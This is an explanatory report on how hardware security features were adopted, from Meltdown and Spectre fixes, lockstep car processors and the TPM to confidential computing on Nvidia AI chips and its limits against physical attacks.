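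The main patch for Meltdown removed most of the operating system's memory from the map that a program uses while it runs. Researchers at Graz University of Technology had published this idea in 2017 as a defence against a less serious leak, so Linux developers could build on their work. The patch made the processor switch maps every time a program asked the operating system for something. Programs that mostly calculate barely slowed down, but databases and storage servers could slow down much more. Microsoft expected most owners of PCs from 2016 or later not to notice the change, but warned of larger slowdowns on older PCs and busy servers.

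Intel began selling laptop processors with a hardware fix for Meltdown in August 2018, about 14 months after Google reported the flaw, and server processors with a fix followed in April 2019. In these chips, instructions that run before the permission check finishes can no longer use the forbidden data. Application developers did not have to change anything, and operating systems could turn off the software patch that slowed the computer.

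Spectre has no single fix. Developers protect risky places in their code one by one, and compilers can replace some of the jumps that attackers exploit. Intel and AMD have added hardware controls that keep one program from influencing another's predictions, but the operating system has to use them correctly, and researchers keep finding gaps. In August 2026, *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reported that two MIT researchers had bypassed Intel's main hardware protection and a software protection for AMD chips. Intel paid them a bounty, while AMD issued a fix. *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (凤凰网, 2026) says that the fix is a change to the Linux kernel and that the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. The following month, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another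 variant, which targets software that generates code while it runs, such as web browsers.

Despite eight years of publicity about Spectre, some newer chip designers have repeated the mistake of designing fast processors without protection from the start. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) describes tests on processors from SiFive and T-Head that found them vulnerable to all the major variants of Spectre. The software defences written for other processors can't be used directly on these chips, so developers have to build new ones, some of which Linux has already adopted.

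### Why Meltdown was the exception

Intel redesigned its chips quickly after Meltdown partly because the fix was small, but the company also had commercial reasons to hurry.

| | Meltdown | Spectre | Rowhammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could buyers switch to a major rival without the flaw? | Yes, AMD | No | No |
| Effect of a thorough hardware fix on speed | Recovers what the patch cost | Likely to slow the processor | Slows the memory |
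| Time to a hardware fix | About 14 months | No complete fix after nine years | Almost ten years to a standard, with use in products unclear |

The software patch had slowed Intel's processors, so the company could sell the hardware fix as a gain in performance, which buyers can measure. A thorough fix for Spectre or Rowhammer would instead make a chip look worse than its rivals in benchmarks. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Hastings and Sethumadhavan described, and it remains even after an alarming demonstration if every company has the same flaw.

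Once an attack is published, chipmakers have reason to choose the cheapest measure that stops it. With Rowhammer, they doubled the refresh rate, added target row refresh (TRR) and recommended error-correcting code (ECC) memory, and researchers defeated all three. Intel's *Rowhammer* makes a similar point, that "security assumptions have a finite lifespan".

In the chipmakers' defence, a low-overhead measure may be the right one when the danger is mostly theoretical. Most of these attacks require the attacker to be running code on the victim's machine already, and someone who can do that often has easier options. Slowing every server in a data centre by 8% is a large and certain loss, while criminals may never use the attacks it would prevent. This argument is weaker for cloud companies, which rent space on the same machine to customers who do not trust each other. They also keep memory for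 a long time. Taneja and Qureshi note that some now move modules from retired servers into new ones, so today's vulnerable DDR5 may stay in use for more than a decade.

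## Features required by standards: car processors and the Trusted Platform Module

JEDEC's memory standard lets manufacturers leave out the strongest defence against Rowhammer, and it is unclear whether any product has it. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, has had much more effect. Chipmakers that sell processors for steering or brakes now routinely add a second copy of the processor core to check the first. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that records how a PC starts, took much longer to matter. An industry group published a standard for it in 2001, and PC makers installed it in hundreds of millions of machines, but few owners used it in its first decade. In 2021, Microsoft required version 2.0 for Windows 11.

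### How ISO 26262 grades risk

ISO 26262 covers the electronics of road vehicles. The first edition appeared in 2011, and the current one, from December 2018, added a part on semiconductors. A carmaker's engineers first list what could go wrong. According to a customer guide from the German chipmaker Infineon, they then rate each hazard by its severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability (how easily the driver could still prevent harm). Together these ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding).

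The standard scores severity and controllability from 1 to 3 and exposure from 1 to 4, with higher numbers for greater danger. Engineers can add the three scores to find the level. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality control. Steering that locks at motorway speed gets the maximum on all three. Synopsys' *Easing Smart Automotive Design and Certification with High-Performance Processors for Safety-Critical Applications* points out that a failed rear-view camera is usually just a nuisance.

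The level determines how chipmakers must deal with two kinds of fault. Systematic faults are mistakes in design or manufacturing, and careful engineering can reduce them. Random faults happen in correctly designed hardware, for example when a neutron or an alpha particle hits a chip and flips a bit. Designers cannot prevent every random fault, so they need a way to detect these faults before they cause an accident.

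### Why a second core

ISO 26262 sets targets for the single-point fault metric, which is roughly the share of random faults that either cannot cause harm or will be caught in time. The target is 90% for ASIL B, 97% for C and 99% for D. Engineers measure failure rates in FIT, the number of failures in a billion hours of operation.

Suppose a processor core has a failure rate of 100 FIT and any failure could send a wrong command to the steering. A million cars that each run for 300 hours a year run for a total of 300 million hours a year. The detection rates below are illustrative.

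| Protection | Faults detected | Undetected faults (FIT) | Undetected faults per year in a million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 30 |
| Regular self-tests in software | 90% | 10 | 3 |
| Second core with comparison | 99.5% | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Only the second core meets the 99% target. ASIL D also limits dangerous failures to 10 FIT overall. With self-tests, the core alone would use up that limit, leaving nothing for the sensors or the motor.

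In this arrangement, known as lockstep, both cores receive the same inputs and run the same instructions, and a separate circuit compares their outputs. Designers often run the second core a couple of clock cycles behind the first, so that a voltage disturbance hits the two at different points in the program and is less likely to cause the same error in both. If the outputs differ, the chip raises an alarm and the car switches to a safe state, for instance by turning off power assistance and warning the driver. Infineon's Aurix TC3xx chips detect faults within microseconds, whereas a software test finds a fault only the next time it runs.

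With two cores in lockstep, the comparison circuit cannot identify which one is wrong, so the chip can stop safely but cannot carry on. A third core would allow a majority vote. The comparison circuit can also fail, so the chip has to test it. Because the second core has faults of its own, the pair in the example would disagree about 60 times a year across the million cars, twice as often as one core would fail. Lockstep also cannot detect a mistake in the program, because both cores make the same mistake.

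Lockstep also uses chip area and power, but software developers have to do very little because the two cores act as a single core and programs run unchanged. Chipmakers could therefore add it without the deadlock between hardware and software that held back other features.

### How the demand reached chipmakers

ISO 26262 is not a law, but EU product-liability law gives carmakers a reason to follow it. Since 1985, that law has made manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if the victim cannot prove negligence. One of the few defences is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. A carmaker that had ignored its industry's own safety standard would struggle to use that defence. It would also face recalls and damage to its reputation, and it is unclear which of these worries carmakers most.

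Carmakers ask the companies that build their control units to comply with the standard, and those companies ask the same of chipmakers. Mutschler reports in *Adding Safety Into Automotive Design* that people throughout the supply chain use the standard's name as shorthand for being ready for safety work.

A chipmaker usually designs a processor before it knows which cars will use it. ISO 26262 therefore allows the chipmaker to assume certain safety requirements, design the chip to meet them and document the assumptions. The company that builds the chip into a control unit then has to check that the assumptions hold. This way, the chipmaker can sell the same part to many customers and spread the cost of the safety work across them.

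In February 2020, Infineon's *Safety in cars* announced that the TC3xx family was the first of its kind with an ASIL D certificate under the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. The testing company SGS TÜV Saar issued the certificate, according to Electronic Specifier's *Embedded safety controller ASIL-D certified*. In the newer TC4x family, Infineon runs all the main cores in lockstep, at up to 500 MHz.

Arm took a more flexible approach with its Cortex-A76AE, a faster processor design for automated driving that it announced in 2018. Customers can run its cores in lockstep pairs, or separately for more speed. This lowers the cost for a buyer who needs the highest level of safety for only some tasks. Arm designed the core with ASIL D in mind, but its customers still have to show that their finished chips are safe.

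Nvidia's Xavier, a chip for self-driving cars, combines many kinds of processor, which makes its safety harder to demonstrate. In 2020, the testing company TÜV SÜD found that it met ASIL C for random hardware faults and ASIL D for the way Nvidia had developed it. Nvidia also put an Aurix chip on its driving computers to supervise the rest. Dataweek's *ASIL-D certified embedded safety controller* (2020) reports that leading automated-driving computers used Aurix in this role. ISO 26262 encourages such pairings because it lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts, for example one at level C and one at level A.

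Makers of fault-tolerant computers for banks were already selling machines with paired processors in the 1980s. ISO 26262 later gave car-chip makers a large group of customers who all wanted the same measurable result, and running paired processors in lockstep was a known way to achieve it.

The same industry has been much less willing to pay for security. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a report that security chips for cars generally cost less than a dollar, yet companies use the cost as a reason to remove them from control units. ISO 26262's fault targets count only random failures, not attacks, so leaving out a security chip does not lower the score. Security chips can also complicate the safety case. According to a paper that Tomlinson and colleagues cite, a TPM is deliberately closed off from the rest of the system, which makes it hard to check from outside that the TPM is working.

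### What a TPM does

A TPM is a small, cheap chip that creates cryptographic keys, stores them and uses them on request. The private keys never leave it unencrypted, so malicious software on the PC cannot copy them. If someone keeps entering the wrong password, the chip slows down its replies.

It also has registers that record how the PC started. Software first computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The TPM never simply overwrites a register with a new fingerprint. As *Basic Security Concepts*, a chapter of the handbook *A Practical Guide to TPM 2.0* (2015), explains, it performs an operation called "extend":

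new value = hash(old value followed by new fingerprint)

With the register starting at zero, a fixed piece of code in the PC's firmware records the fingerprint of the next program, the boot loader, before running it. The boot loader does the same for the operating system's core. If an attacker has replaced the boot loader, the firmware records the altered version before it runs, and the final value differs from the expected one. The attacker can add more fingerprints, but finding one that restores the expected value is practically impossible with a secure hash.

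The PC can use this record to "seal" a key, so that the TPM releases the key only when the registers hold the right values. Microsoft's disk encryption, BitLocker, can protect a laptop's data this way. The PC can also use the record for remote attestation, in which another computer sends a random number and the TPM signs that number together with the register values. The random number shows that the reply is new, and the signature shows that it came from that TPM. The other computer then compares the values with a list of those it accepts.

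In *Trust and Trusted Computing Platforms* (2011), Fisher, McCune and Andrews of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute describe the weaknesses of this design. Attestation identifies the software that started but does not show that it is secure. A PC may load hundreds or thousands of separate pieces of code, and one unmeasured piece breaks the chain. Every software update changes the fingerprints, so somebody has to keep the list of accepted ones up to date.

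### The quarrel over "trusted computing"

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in 1999. According to FIDIS, a European research network on identity, the alliance published version 1.0 of its specification in February 2001. IBM had already been selling PCs with a similar chip, and other companies were working on theirs, so the members had reason to want a common standard. Yet according to Tech Monitor, IBM was still the only company with products that supported the specification two years later. The Trusted Computing Group replaced the alliance in 2003 and still maintains the TPM standard.

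By then the project had become controversial. In *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that it would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. Film and music companies could refuse to send files to any player that did not enforce their rules. Anderson was more worried about competition. A law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients might need permission from all of them to move to a rival word processor, which would allow Microsoft to raise its prices. He also thought that Intel had sought partners because of the public reaction to an earlier identification feature, the Pentium III serial number.

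Safford (2002) had replied to an earlier version of these arguments in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*. He worked on the chip at IBM and tested his statements on a PC that had one. He pointed out that the chip only answered requests, so it could not stop a program from running. It had no list of banned software, and owners could switch it off. Its designers had not protected it against an owner with tools and physical access, which serious copy protection would have required. Safford opposed copy protection but thought it made no more sense to blame the TPM for it than to blame encryption for helping terrorists.

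Safford was right about the chip, and Anderson's 2003 version describes it as a passive monitor. But Safford's corrections did not settle Anderson's main concern, which was what powerful companies could do with the chip. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, set out the problem more precisely in *Trusted Computing* (2003). He agreed that the hardware would improve security and would not prevent anyone from running the software of their choice, but he objected to remote attestation. At the time, some banks' websites required Microsoft's browser, and people got round this by setting other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. With attestation, the bank could detect the substitution and refuse access. The chip's supporters said that attestation was voluntary, but Schoen replied that people would have little choice if the services they needed required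 it.

Schoen proposed a feature called Owner Override, which would let an owner sitting at the computer tell the TPM to sign a false report, for instance that the computer was running the bank's preferred browser. A virus could not do this remotely, so attestation would still reveal changes that the owner had not made. But nobody could use attestation to check on an owner they did not trust, which Schoen acknowledged would rule out some useful applications, such as preventing cheating in online games.

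The Trusted Computing Group did not adopt Owner Override, but it did respond to some complaints about privacy. *History of the TPM*, another chapter of the 2015 handbook, explains that the first chips relied on an outside service to certify that a key came from a genuine TPM without revealing which one. Hardly anyone set up such services, and privacy groups objected. Version 1.2 therefore added a method that lets a TPM prove it is genuine without identifying itself. This change preserved what the companies wanted from attestation, much of which Owner Override would have removed.

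Most of what Anderson feared did not happen on PCs, but this is weak evidence that he was wrong, because for years hardly anybody used the chips. At least one use that Schoen's proposal would have prevented is now common. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that many video games use the TPM to counter cheating, and presents this as a precedent for putting controls in AI chips.

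### Hundreds of millions of unused chips

TPM chips spread quickly. *History of the TPM* reports that by 2005 it was hard to find a business PC without one. The designers had kept the chip very cheap by leaving everything they could to software, so PC makers risked little by including it. Some large buyers also insisted on it, including the US defence department, which began requiring TPMs in its new computers in 2007.

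Owners were much slower to use TPMs than PC makers were to install them. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2010 estimate that PC makers had installed 250 million TPMs and that owners had activated fewer than 1% of them. In *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs* (September 2011), Wilson reported twice as many chips, while the Trusted Computing Group cites estimates of almost a billion from 2010. These totals differ too much to be reliable, but independent accounts agree that most of the chips were idle. Wilson attended a trusted computing conference sponsored by the US National Security Agency, where a speaker asked everyone who thought the technology was ready to deploy to stand up, and nobody did.

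Fisher and colleagues thought the main reason for the TPM's limited use was a lack of software. Programmers had to work at the lowest levels of the operating system to use the chip, and few had the skills. Ordinary users wanted a finished product, such as an encrypted disk, rather than basic functions they would have to assemble into one. Setting up the chips was also expensive. The head of Wave Systems, which sold TPM software, told Wilson that a PC ready for trusted computing might cost about $300 more than a standard one. His largest examples of TPM use were the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers, with 85,000 users, and the chemicals company BASF, with about 80,000 devices.

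In the earlier example of a chipmaker and a software maker, the software maker supports the hardware once it exists. Here, software makers did not, even with hundreds of millions of chips installed. This suggests that most of them expected to gain too little to justify the work, which installing more chips could not change.

The problem persisted well beyond 2011. Waller (2018), in *Security Technology Adoption; Building Hardware Is Just the Start*, observed that the industry had produced standards and products for roots of trust, and many processor features for running code in protected areas, yet "very few applications actually support these features". Waller led platform security research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and had represented it in the Trusted Computing Group. His argument applies to secure hardware in general, but it helps explain the TPM's first decade, because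 the TPM standard specified how to build the chip without giving anyone a reason to use it.

### Microsoft makes it compulsory

Version 2.0 of the TPM standard came out in 2014. The group began work on it after cryptographers found a weakness in SHA-1, the hash function version 1.2 depended on. The new version lets manufacturers replace such functions without rewriting the whole standard, and a 2026 update added methods designed to resist quantum computers. Microsoft supplied a full-time editor for the 2.0 specification and, from July 2016, required PC makers to include TPM 2.0 in new Windows 10 models and turn it on.

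Many PCs no longer needed a separate TPM chip. FOSDEM's *Recent TPM security enhancements to the Linux kernel* (2025) describes how Intel and AMD run the TPM as firmware on small security processors they already build into their products. The TPM, whose standard people outside the two companies had helped write, thus became a regular function of their chips.

When Microsoft announced Windows 11 in June 2021, it extended the requirement to PCs that people already owned. To upgrade, these PCs needed TPM 2.0, support for a start-up check called Secure Boot, and an approved processor, mostly from 2018 or later. Some owners only had to turn on their TPM, using instructions Microsoft published, but others could not upgrade. Free security updates for Windows 10 would end on 14 October 2025, and businesses that wanted updates after that had to pay $61 per PC for the first year, $122 for the second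 and $244 for the third.

Many owners were angry that their fast, working computers did not qualify for Windows 11. Windows Latest (2025) called the TPM the biggest hurdle for Windows 10 users and noted that Microsoft had published a way to install Windows 11 on PCs with the older TPM 1.2. Environmental and consumer groups objected to the waste, and TweakTown's *Microsoft kills hope old PCs will run Windows 11* cites an estimate that as many as 240 million PCs could end up in landfill. Microsoft kept the requirement, and in late 2024 its product manager Steven Hosking called TPM 2.0 "a necessity", according to ITPro's *Microsoft refuses to back down on Windows 11 hardware requirements*. At that point, 61.8% of Windows PCs still ran Windows 10 and 34.9% ran Windows 11, according to figures from the web-traffic firm StatCounter cited in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's Windows 11 TPM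 Requirement Are Here to Stay* (2024).

Estimates of how many PCs Microsoft excluded vary widely. Gadget Hacks reports that in November 2025 Dell's chief operating officer put the number at about 500 million and said that another 500 million could run Windows 11 but had not upgraded. The share seems to have been smaller among business PCs. Windows Report's *Millions of Business PCs to Miss Windows 11 Upgrade Deadline, Analysts Warn* cites the research firm Omdia, which counted 550 million business PCs on Windows 10 and expected about half to miss the deadline. About 20% of that half, or 55 million, failed the hardware requirements.

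None of these figures measures the effect of the TPM requirement alone. Many PCs from 2016 and 2017 have TPM 2.0 but a processor that is not on Microsoft's list, so the list may well have excluded more machines than the TPM requirement did. The two rules also benefited Microsoft's partners, because people who could not upgrade had a reason to buy a new PC.

The requirement assured software makers for the first time that every supported Windows 11 PC would have a working TPM. Microsoft now makes more use of the chip. Since 2024, new installations of Windows 11 have encrypted the disk automatically on most PCs when the owner signs in with a Microsoft account, using the TPM to protect the key. Owners do not have to know that the chip exists, as Fisher and colleagues recommended in 2011.

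### Who pays for leaving the feature out

Industry experts wrote both standards, and neither is a law, but the consequences of ignoring them have differed. A chipmaker without a safe enough processor loses carmakers as customers, because they could be held responsible for deaths. For most of the TPM's history, a software maker could ignore the chip without losing anything. After 2021, a PC maker that left it out could not sell its machines with the current version of Windows.

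ISO 26262 also deals with the "market for lemons" better than the TPM standard does. Carmakers can ask for 99% fault coverage and have an independent laboratory check the evidence. Windows 11 checks that a PC has a TPM of the right version, which reveals little about how well the TPM is made or how much it protects the owner. The defence department's purchasing rule had a similar weakness, because a buyer that requires a chip but does not use it creates no demand for the chip to work well.

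The years in which the TPM went largely unused still helped Microsoft to require it later. When Windows 11 made TPM 2.0 a requirement in 2021, manufacturers had been fitting it to new PCs for five years, and it cost almost nothing to include. The same requirement in 2007 would have excluded most home computers, and Microsoft would probably have had to withdraw it. The earlier work on the standard made the requirement affordable, but imposing it took a company with Microsoft's power over the PC market. Large cloud companies have comparable power over the makers of server chips, and some have used it to promote Caliptra, a shared design for a root of trust inside the chip.

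## Confidential computing, from Intel's enclaves to Nvidia's AI chips

Encryption protects data in storage or crossing a network, but a program normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever runs the machine can then read it. Confidential computing prevents this by running the program in a part of the machine that the operator cannot read. Intel released its version for PCs in 2015, cloud companies turned it into a server feature, and Nvidia has offered it on AI chips since 2023. Proposals for verifying how companies use AI chips rely on several of the same components, but chipmakers designed these for customers who trust the data center's owner not to tamper with the hardware.

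### How a customer checks a distant chip

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented server. It first sends a program that contains no secrets. The processor loads the program into a protected area of memory and stops all other software from reading that area. Even the operating system and the hypervisor, which divides the server among customers, cannot read it. The processor also encrypts everything it writes from this area to the memory chips, using a key that never leaves the processor.

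As the processor loads the program, it computes a hash of the code, called a measurement. Unlike a TPM's record, which covers everything that started on the machine, the measurement covers only the protected area, so the hospital has much less software to check.

As with a TPM, the hospital then sends a random number and gets back a signed statement. The statement contains that number, the measurement, the processor's firmware version and a public key that the program has just created. The hospital checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If both are right, it encrypts the records so that only the program can open them. If the operator has changed the program, the measurement differs and the hospital sends nothing.

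A customer who skips the check gets little protection. In a review of Intel's current system, Google warns that an environment becomes trustworthy only once the customer has checked it, and that customers who delegate the check are still responsible for the decision. The scheme also depends on keeping the signing key secret, because anyone who has it can sign a false statement.

### Intel SGX and the move to virtual machines

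Academics published the main ideas long before Intel had a product. Stanford's XOM design of 2000 and MIT's AEGIS of 2003 both kept a program's memory secret from the operating system. Intel described its own design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), in 2013 and released it in 2015. With SGX, a developer moves the sensitive part of an application into a protected area called an enclave.

According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Intel designed SGX for copy protection on desktop PCs, and cloud companies reused it because it was already available and they needed something quickly. Software for playing 4K Blu-ray discs required SGX. The messaging app Signal used enclaves on its servers to check which of a person's contacts had accounts, without seeing the contact list.

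From 2017, researchers published a series of attacks on SGX. They extracted secrets by timing the processor's cache, by exploiting flaws related to Meltdown and by lowering the processor's voltage until it produced errors. Some obtained the keys that sign attestations. Intel responded with firmware updates, new keys and changes to later chips.

In 2021 Intel left SGX out of its new desktop processors but kept it in server chips. PCs with the new processors could not play 4K Blu-ray discs with the official software, which required SGX. Few other consumer programs used SGX, so Intel probably saw little reason to keep repairing it in desktop chips.

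SGX was also awkward for cloud customers. Developers had to split their programs in two, and on early chips all enclaves shared only 128 MB of protected memory. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), introduced in 2016, instead protects a whole virtual machine, the self-contained system that a cloud customer rents, so existing programs run without changes. AMD later added SEV-SNP, which stops the hypervisor from tampering with the protected memory. Intel followed with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which reached its server chips in 2023.

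Protecting a whole virtual machine weakens the guarantee somewhat, because the protected area now contains an entire operating system, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that system can get at the data without breaking the hardware. Customers accepted the weaker guarantee because they could adopt the technology without rewriting their software.

### From Microsoft's research to Nvidia's GPUs

These features protected only the main processor, while most AI work runs on GPUs. In *Graviton*, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) proposed a GPU that could run protected programs. They tested the idea on ordinary Nvidia cards, emulating the missing hardware in software, and measured a slowdown of 17 to 33%, mostly from encrypting the traffic to and from the GPU.

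Graviton came out of Microsoft Research, and Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips in large numbers for its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* lists what its researchers wanted from a GPU: isolated memory, a root of trust that could sign attestations, and encrypted links to the main processor and to other GPUs. The researchers also accepted a chipmaker's constraints that the protection not slow the GPU much, make it run hotter or require large changes to its design.

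To satisfy film studios, Nvidia had already designed its GPUs to lock decoded video into a region of memory that most of the chip's circuits could not copy elsewhere. Some of Nvidia's engineers wondered whether a similar region could hold a customer's data. They used new firmware to build a partial version on the A100 GPU, and Microsoft offered it to selected Azure customers. It kept data secret but not code, and it did not prevent tampering with either.

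Full protection required new circuits, which the engineers requested late in the development of the next GPU, the H100. Nvidia's other teams found a way to include them. Nvidia released the feature for early testing in July 2023, less than five years after *Graviton* appeared. Shadow stacks, by comparison, took about 15 years to get from the academic work on control-flow integrity to Intel's first product.

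This was quicker because the researchers worked for a major customer, Nvidia could reuse an existing idea, and programs written for its GPUs needed few or no changes. Nvidia also relied on AMD's SEV or Intel's TDX to protect the virtual machine that controls the GPU, so it did not have to build the whole system.

In confidential mode, Nvidia's H100 GPU blocks the main processor and other GPUs from reading its protected memory. The GPU also cannot read the protected memory of the customer's virtual machine, so the two exchange encrypted data through a shared area. Each GPU has its own key and signs an attestation of its firmware and settings. The customer's software checks this attestation before using the GPU. Nvidia can also revoke a GPU's certificate.

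Large AI models need many GPUs, and newer generations of Nvidia's GPUs extend confidential computing to larger groups of them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the first two generations in the table, and Nvidia's introduction to the Vera Rubin platform describes the third.

| Generation | Main processor | Links between GPUs | GPUs in one protected group |
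|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Intel or AMD | Not encrypted | Up to 8 |
| Blackwell (B200) | Intel or AMD | Encrypted | Up to 8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Nvidia's Vera | Encrypted | 72 |

Nvidia's previous main processor, Grace, had no confidential computing, so the racks that combined Grace with Blackwell GPUs, which run many of the largest AI systems, did not protect the work done on the main processor. Its successor, Vera, adds that protection. Nvidia lists the Vera Rubin rack as in full production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave.

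### What the protection costs

The measured slowdown varies widely with the task. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary language-model queries on Hopper GPUs. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100 that had to keep swapping models in and out of its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested both queries and training on a server with eight B200s.

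| Task | Source | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical queries, Hopper | Zhu and colleagues | Under 7% for most |
| Queries with model swapping, H100 | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 31–41% |
| Queries, well-configured software, B200 | Asad and Grunseid | About 1–3% |
| Queries, standard software, B200 | Asad and Grunseid | 30–40% |
| Training on eight B200s | Asad and Grunseid | 10–13% |

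The GPU calculates at full speed because data in its own memory is not encrypted, but moving data and commands takes longer. On early H100 systems, encryption limited transfers from the main processor to about 4 GB per second, so a 40 GB model would take 10 seconds to load. That delay is negligible for a server that runs one model all day but significant for one that changes models every few minutes.

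Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode also adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In a test with roughly 181 commands per step, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling them into a single command cut the slowdown to 4%. Developers can therefore fix most of the slowdown for queries in software, but the slowdown in training comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs and is harder to avoid.

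Both researchers work at Confidential.ai and have an interest in a low figure. But they ran each test on the same machine with the protection on and off, and their result for well-configured queries is in line with Zhu and colleagues' earlier one. With a slowdown of 1 to 3%, speed is no longer a strong reason to leave the protection off for this kind of work.

### Attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, two academic teams showed how someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. Researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham built one that KU Leuven says costs under 50 euros.

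Server processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted output. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at an address, an observer sees only two patterns and can work out which is which. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue used this to build a dictionary of encrypted values, according to Intel (2025). The KU Leuven device instead redirected memory addresses, which let the researchers read and change protected data. Both methods could expose the keys that sign SGX attestations.

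Those two attacks worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. In October, the Georgia Tech and Purdue team extended its attack to DDR5, which the newest servers use, and named the new version TEE.fail. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which a server's operator already has. Breaking the protection on the main processor also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, SecurityWeek reported, because a customer relies on a protected virtual machine on that processor to check the GPU.

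The first SGX chips had better protection against some of these methods. They kept counters and checksums for the protected memory, so the processor could detect if someone put back old data. This was practical for 128 MB but impractical for the hundreds of gigabytes in a server. When Intel brought SGX to large servers in 2021, it used encryption without those checks and disclosed this at the time. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) reported another attack that replays old encrypted data.

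The chipmakers consider such attacks outside the protection they promised. AMD plans no fix for the October attack, according to its notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel also treats the attack as out of scope, though it recommends an optional integrity check on its newer server chips, which gives some extra protection against attacks that redirect addresses.

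Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on memory buses among Nvidia's goals, and they exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But Nvidia depended on Intel and AMD to protect the server's memory, and neither covered interposers. A customer who read only Nvidia's paper would have expected protection that the whole system didn't provide.

### When the owner is the party being checked

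For most cloud customers, it is reasonable that chipmakers don't promise protection against physical attacks. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company mainly worries about hackers, other customers and careless administrators. The cloud company guards its buildings and would lose a lot of business if its staff attached devices to customers' servers. Flashbots, which develops software for cryptocurrency markets, deals with the risk of physical attacks by letting operators run its system only in vetted clouds. Schneier, however, argues that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves should withstand.

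The limit matters much more if a regulator or a foreign government wants to check what an AI company does with its own chips. The company has physical access to the chips, skilled engineers and as much time as it wants. If it extracts a signing key, it can report that a server is running an approved program while the server does something else. The verifier could revoke the key, but only after discovering the theft, which the company has a strong incentive to hide.

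Intel advises customers to find out who physically controls a machine, which its certificates can help show. This is good advice for someone choosing between cloud companies, but it does not help a verifier who already knows who controls the machine and does not trust them.

An attacker can show a customer a valid attestation from one server while diverting the connection to another, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. An AI company could similarly try to answer every check from a compliant server while other servers did the forbidden work, so a verifier also needs to know which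 chips exist and which of them is replying.

Confidential computing is still a useful starting point for verification proposals. It gives chips unique identities, and it provides signed measurements of software and a way to check a computation without revealing the model or its data. It does not protect chips from physical tampering by their owners, so FlexHEG, one verification proposal, adds a tamper-resistant enclosure.

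Chipmakers build physical protection for customers who will pay for it. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). Protecting a server with many separate memory modules is harder, and ordinary cloud customers have not given AMD or Intel much reason to try.

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

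Attestation is only as trustworthy as the root of trust, the component that measures the software and holds the keys. Chipmakers traditionally designed their own roots of trust and kept the details secret, so a cloud company that bought processors, GPUs and storage from several suppliers had to trust several designs. In 2022, Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia announced a shared design, Caliptra, through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* describes Caliptra as a reusable block that chipmakers can build into processors, GPUs and other accelerators.

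The project publishes Caliptra's specification, circuit design and firmware, and anyone can use them or propose changes. But the four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the project.

A shared block saves chipmakers money because they pay for the design once. Suppose designing and testing a root of trust costs 10, and fitting it into a particular chip costs 2. Five chipmakers would spend 60 in total working separately, but 20 with a shared design. Their customers save as well, because they can examine one design instead of five. However, a mistake in the shared block could affect all five companies' chips.

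Publishing the design also reduces the "market for lemons" problem, since buyers can look for weaknesses before they order. It does not prove that the factory built the published design, so buyers still have to trust the manufacturer or test samples. It also does not protect a program's data from an interposer, although an attacker cannot read signing keys off the memory bus if the root of trust keeps them inside the chip.

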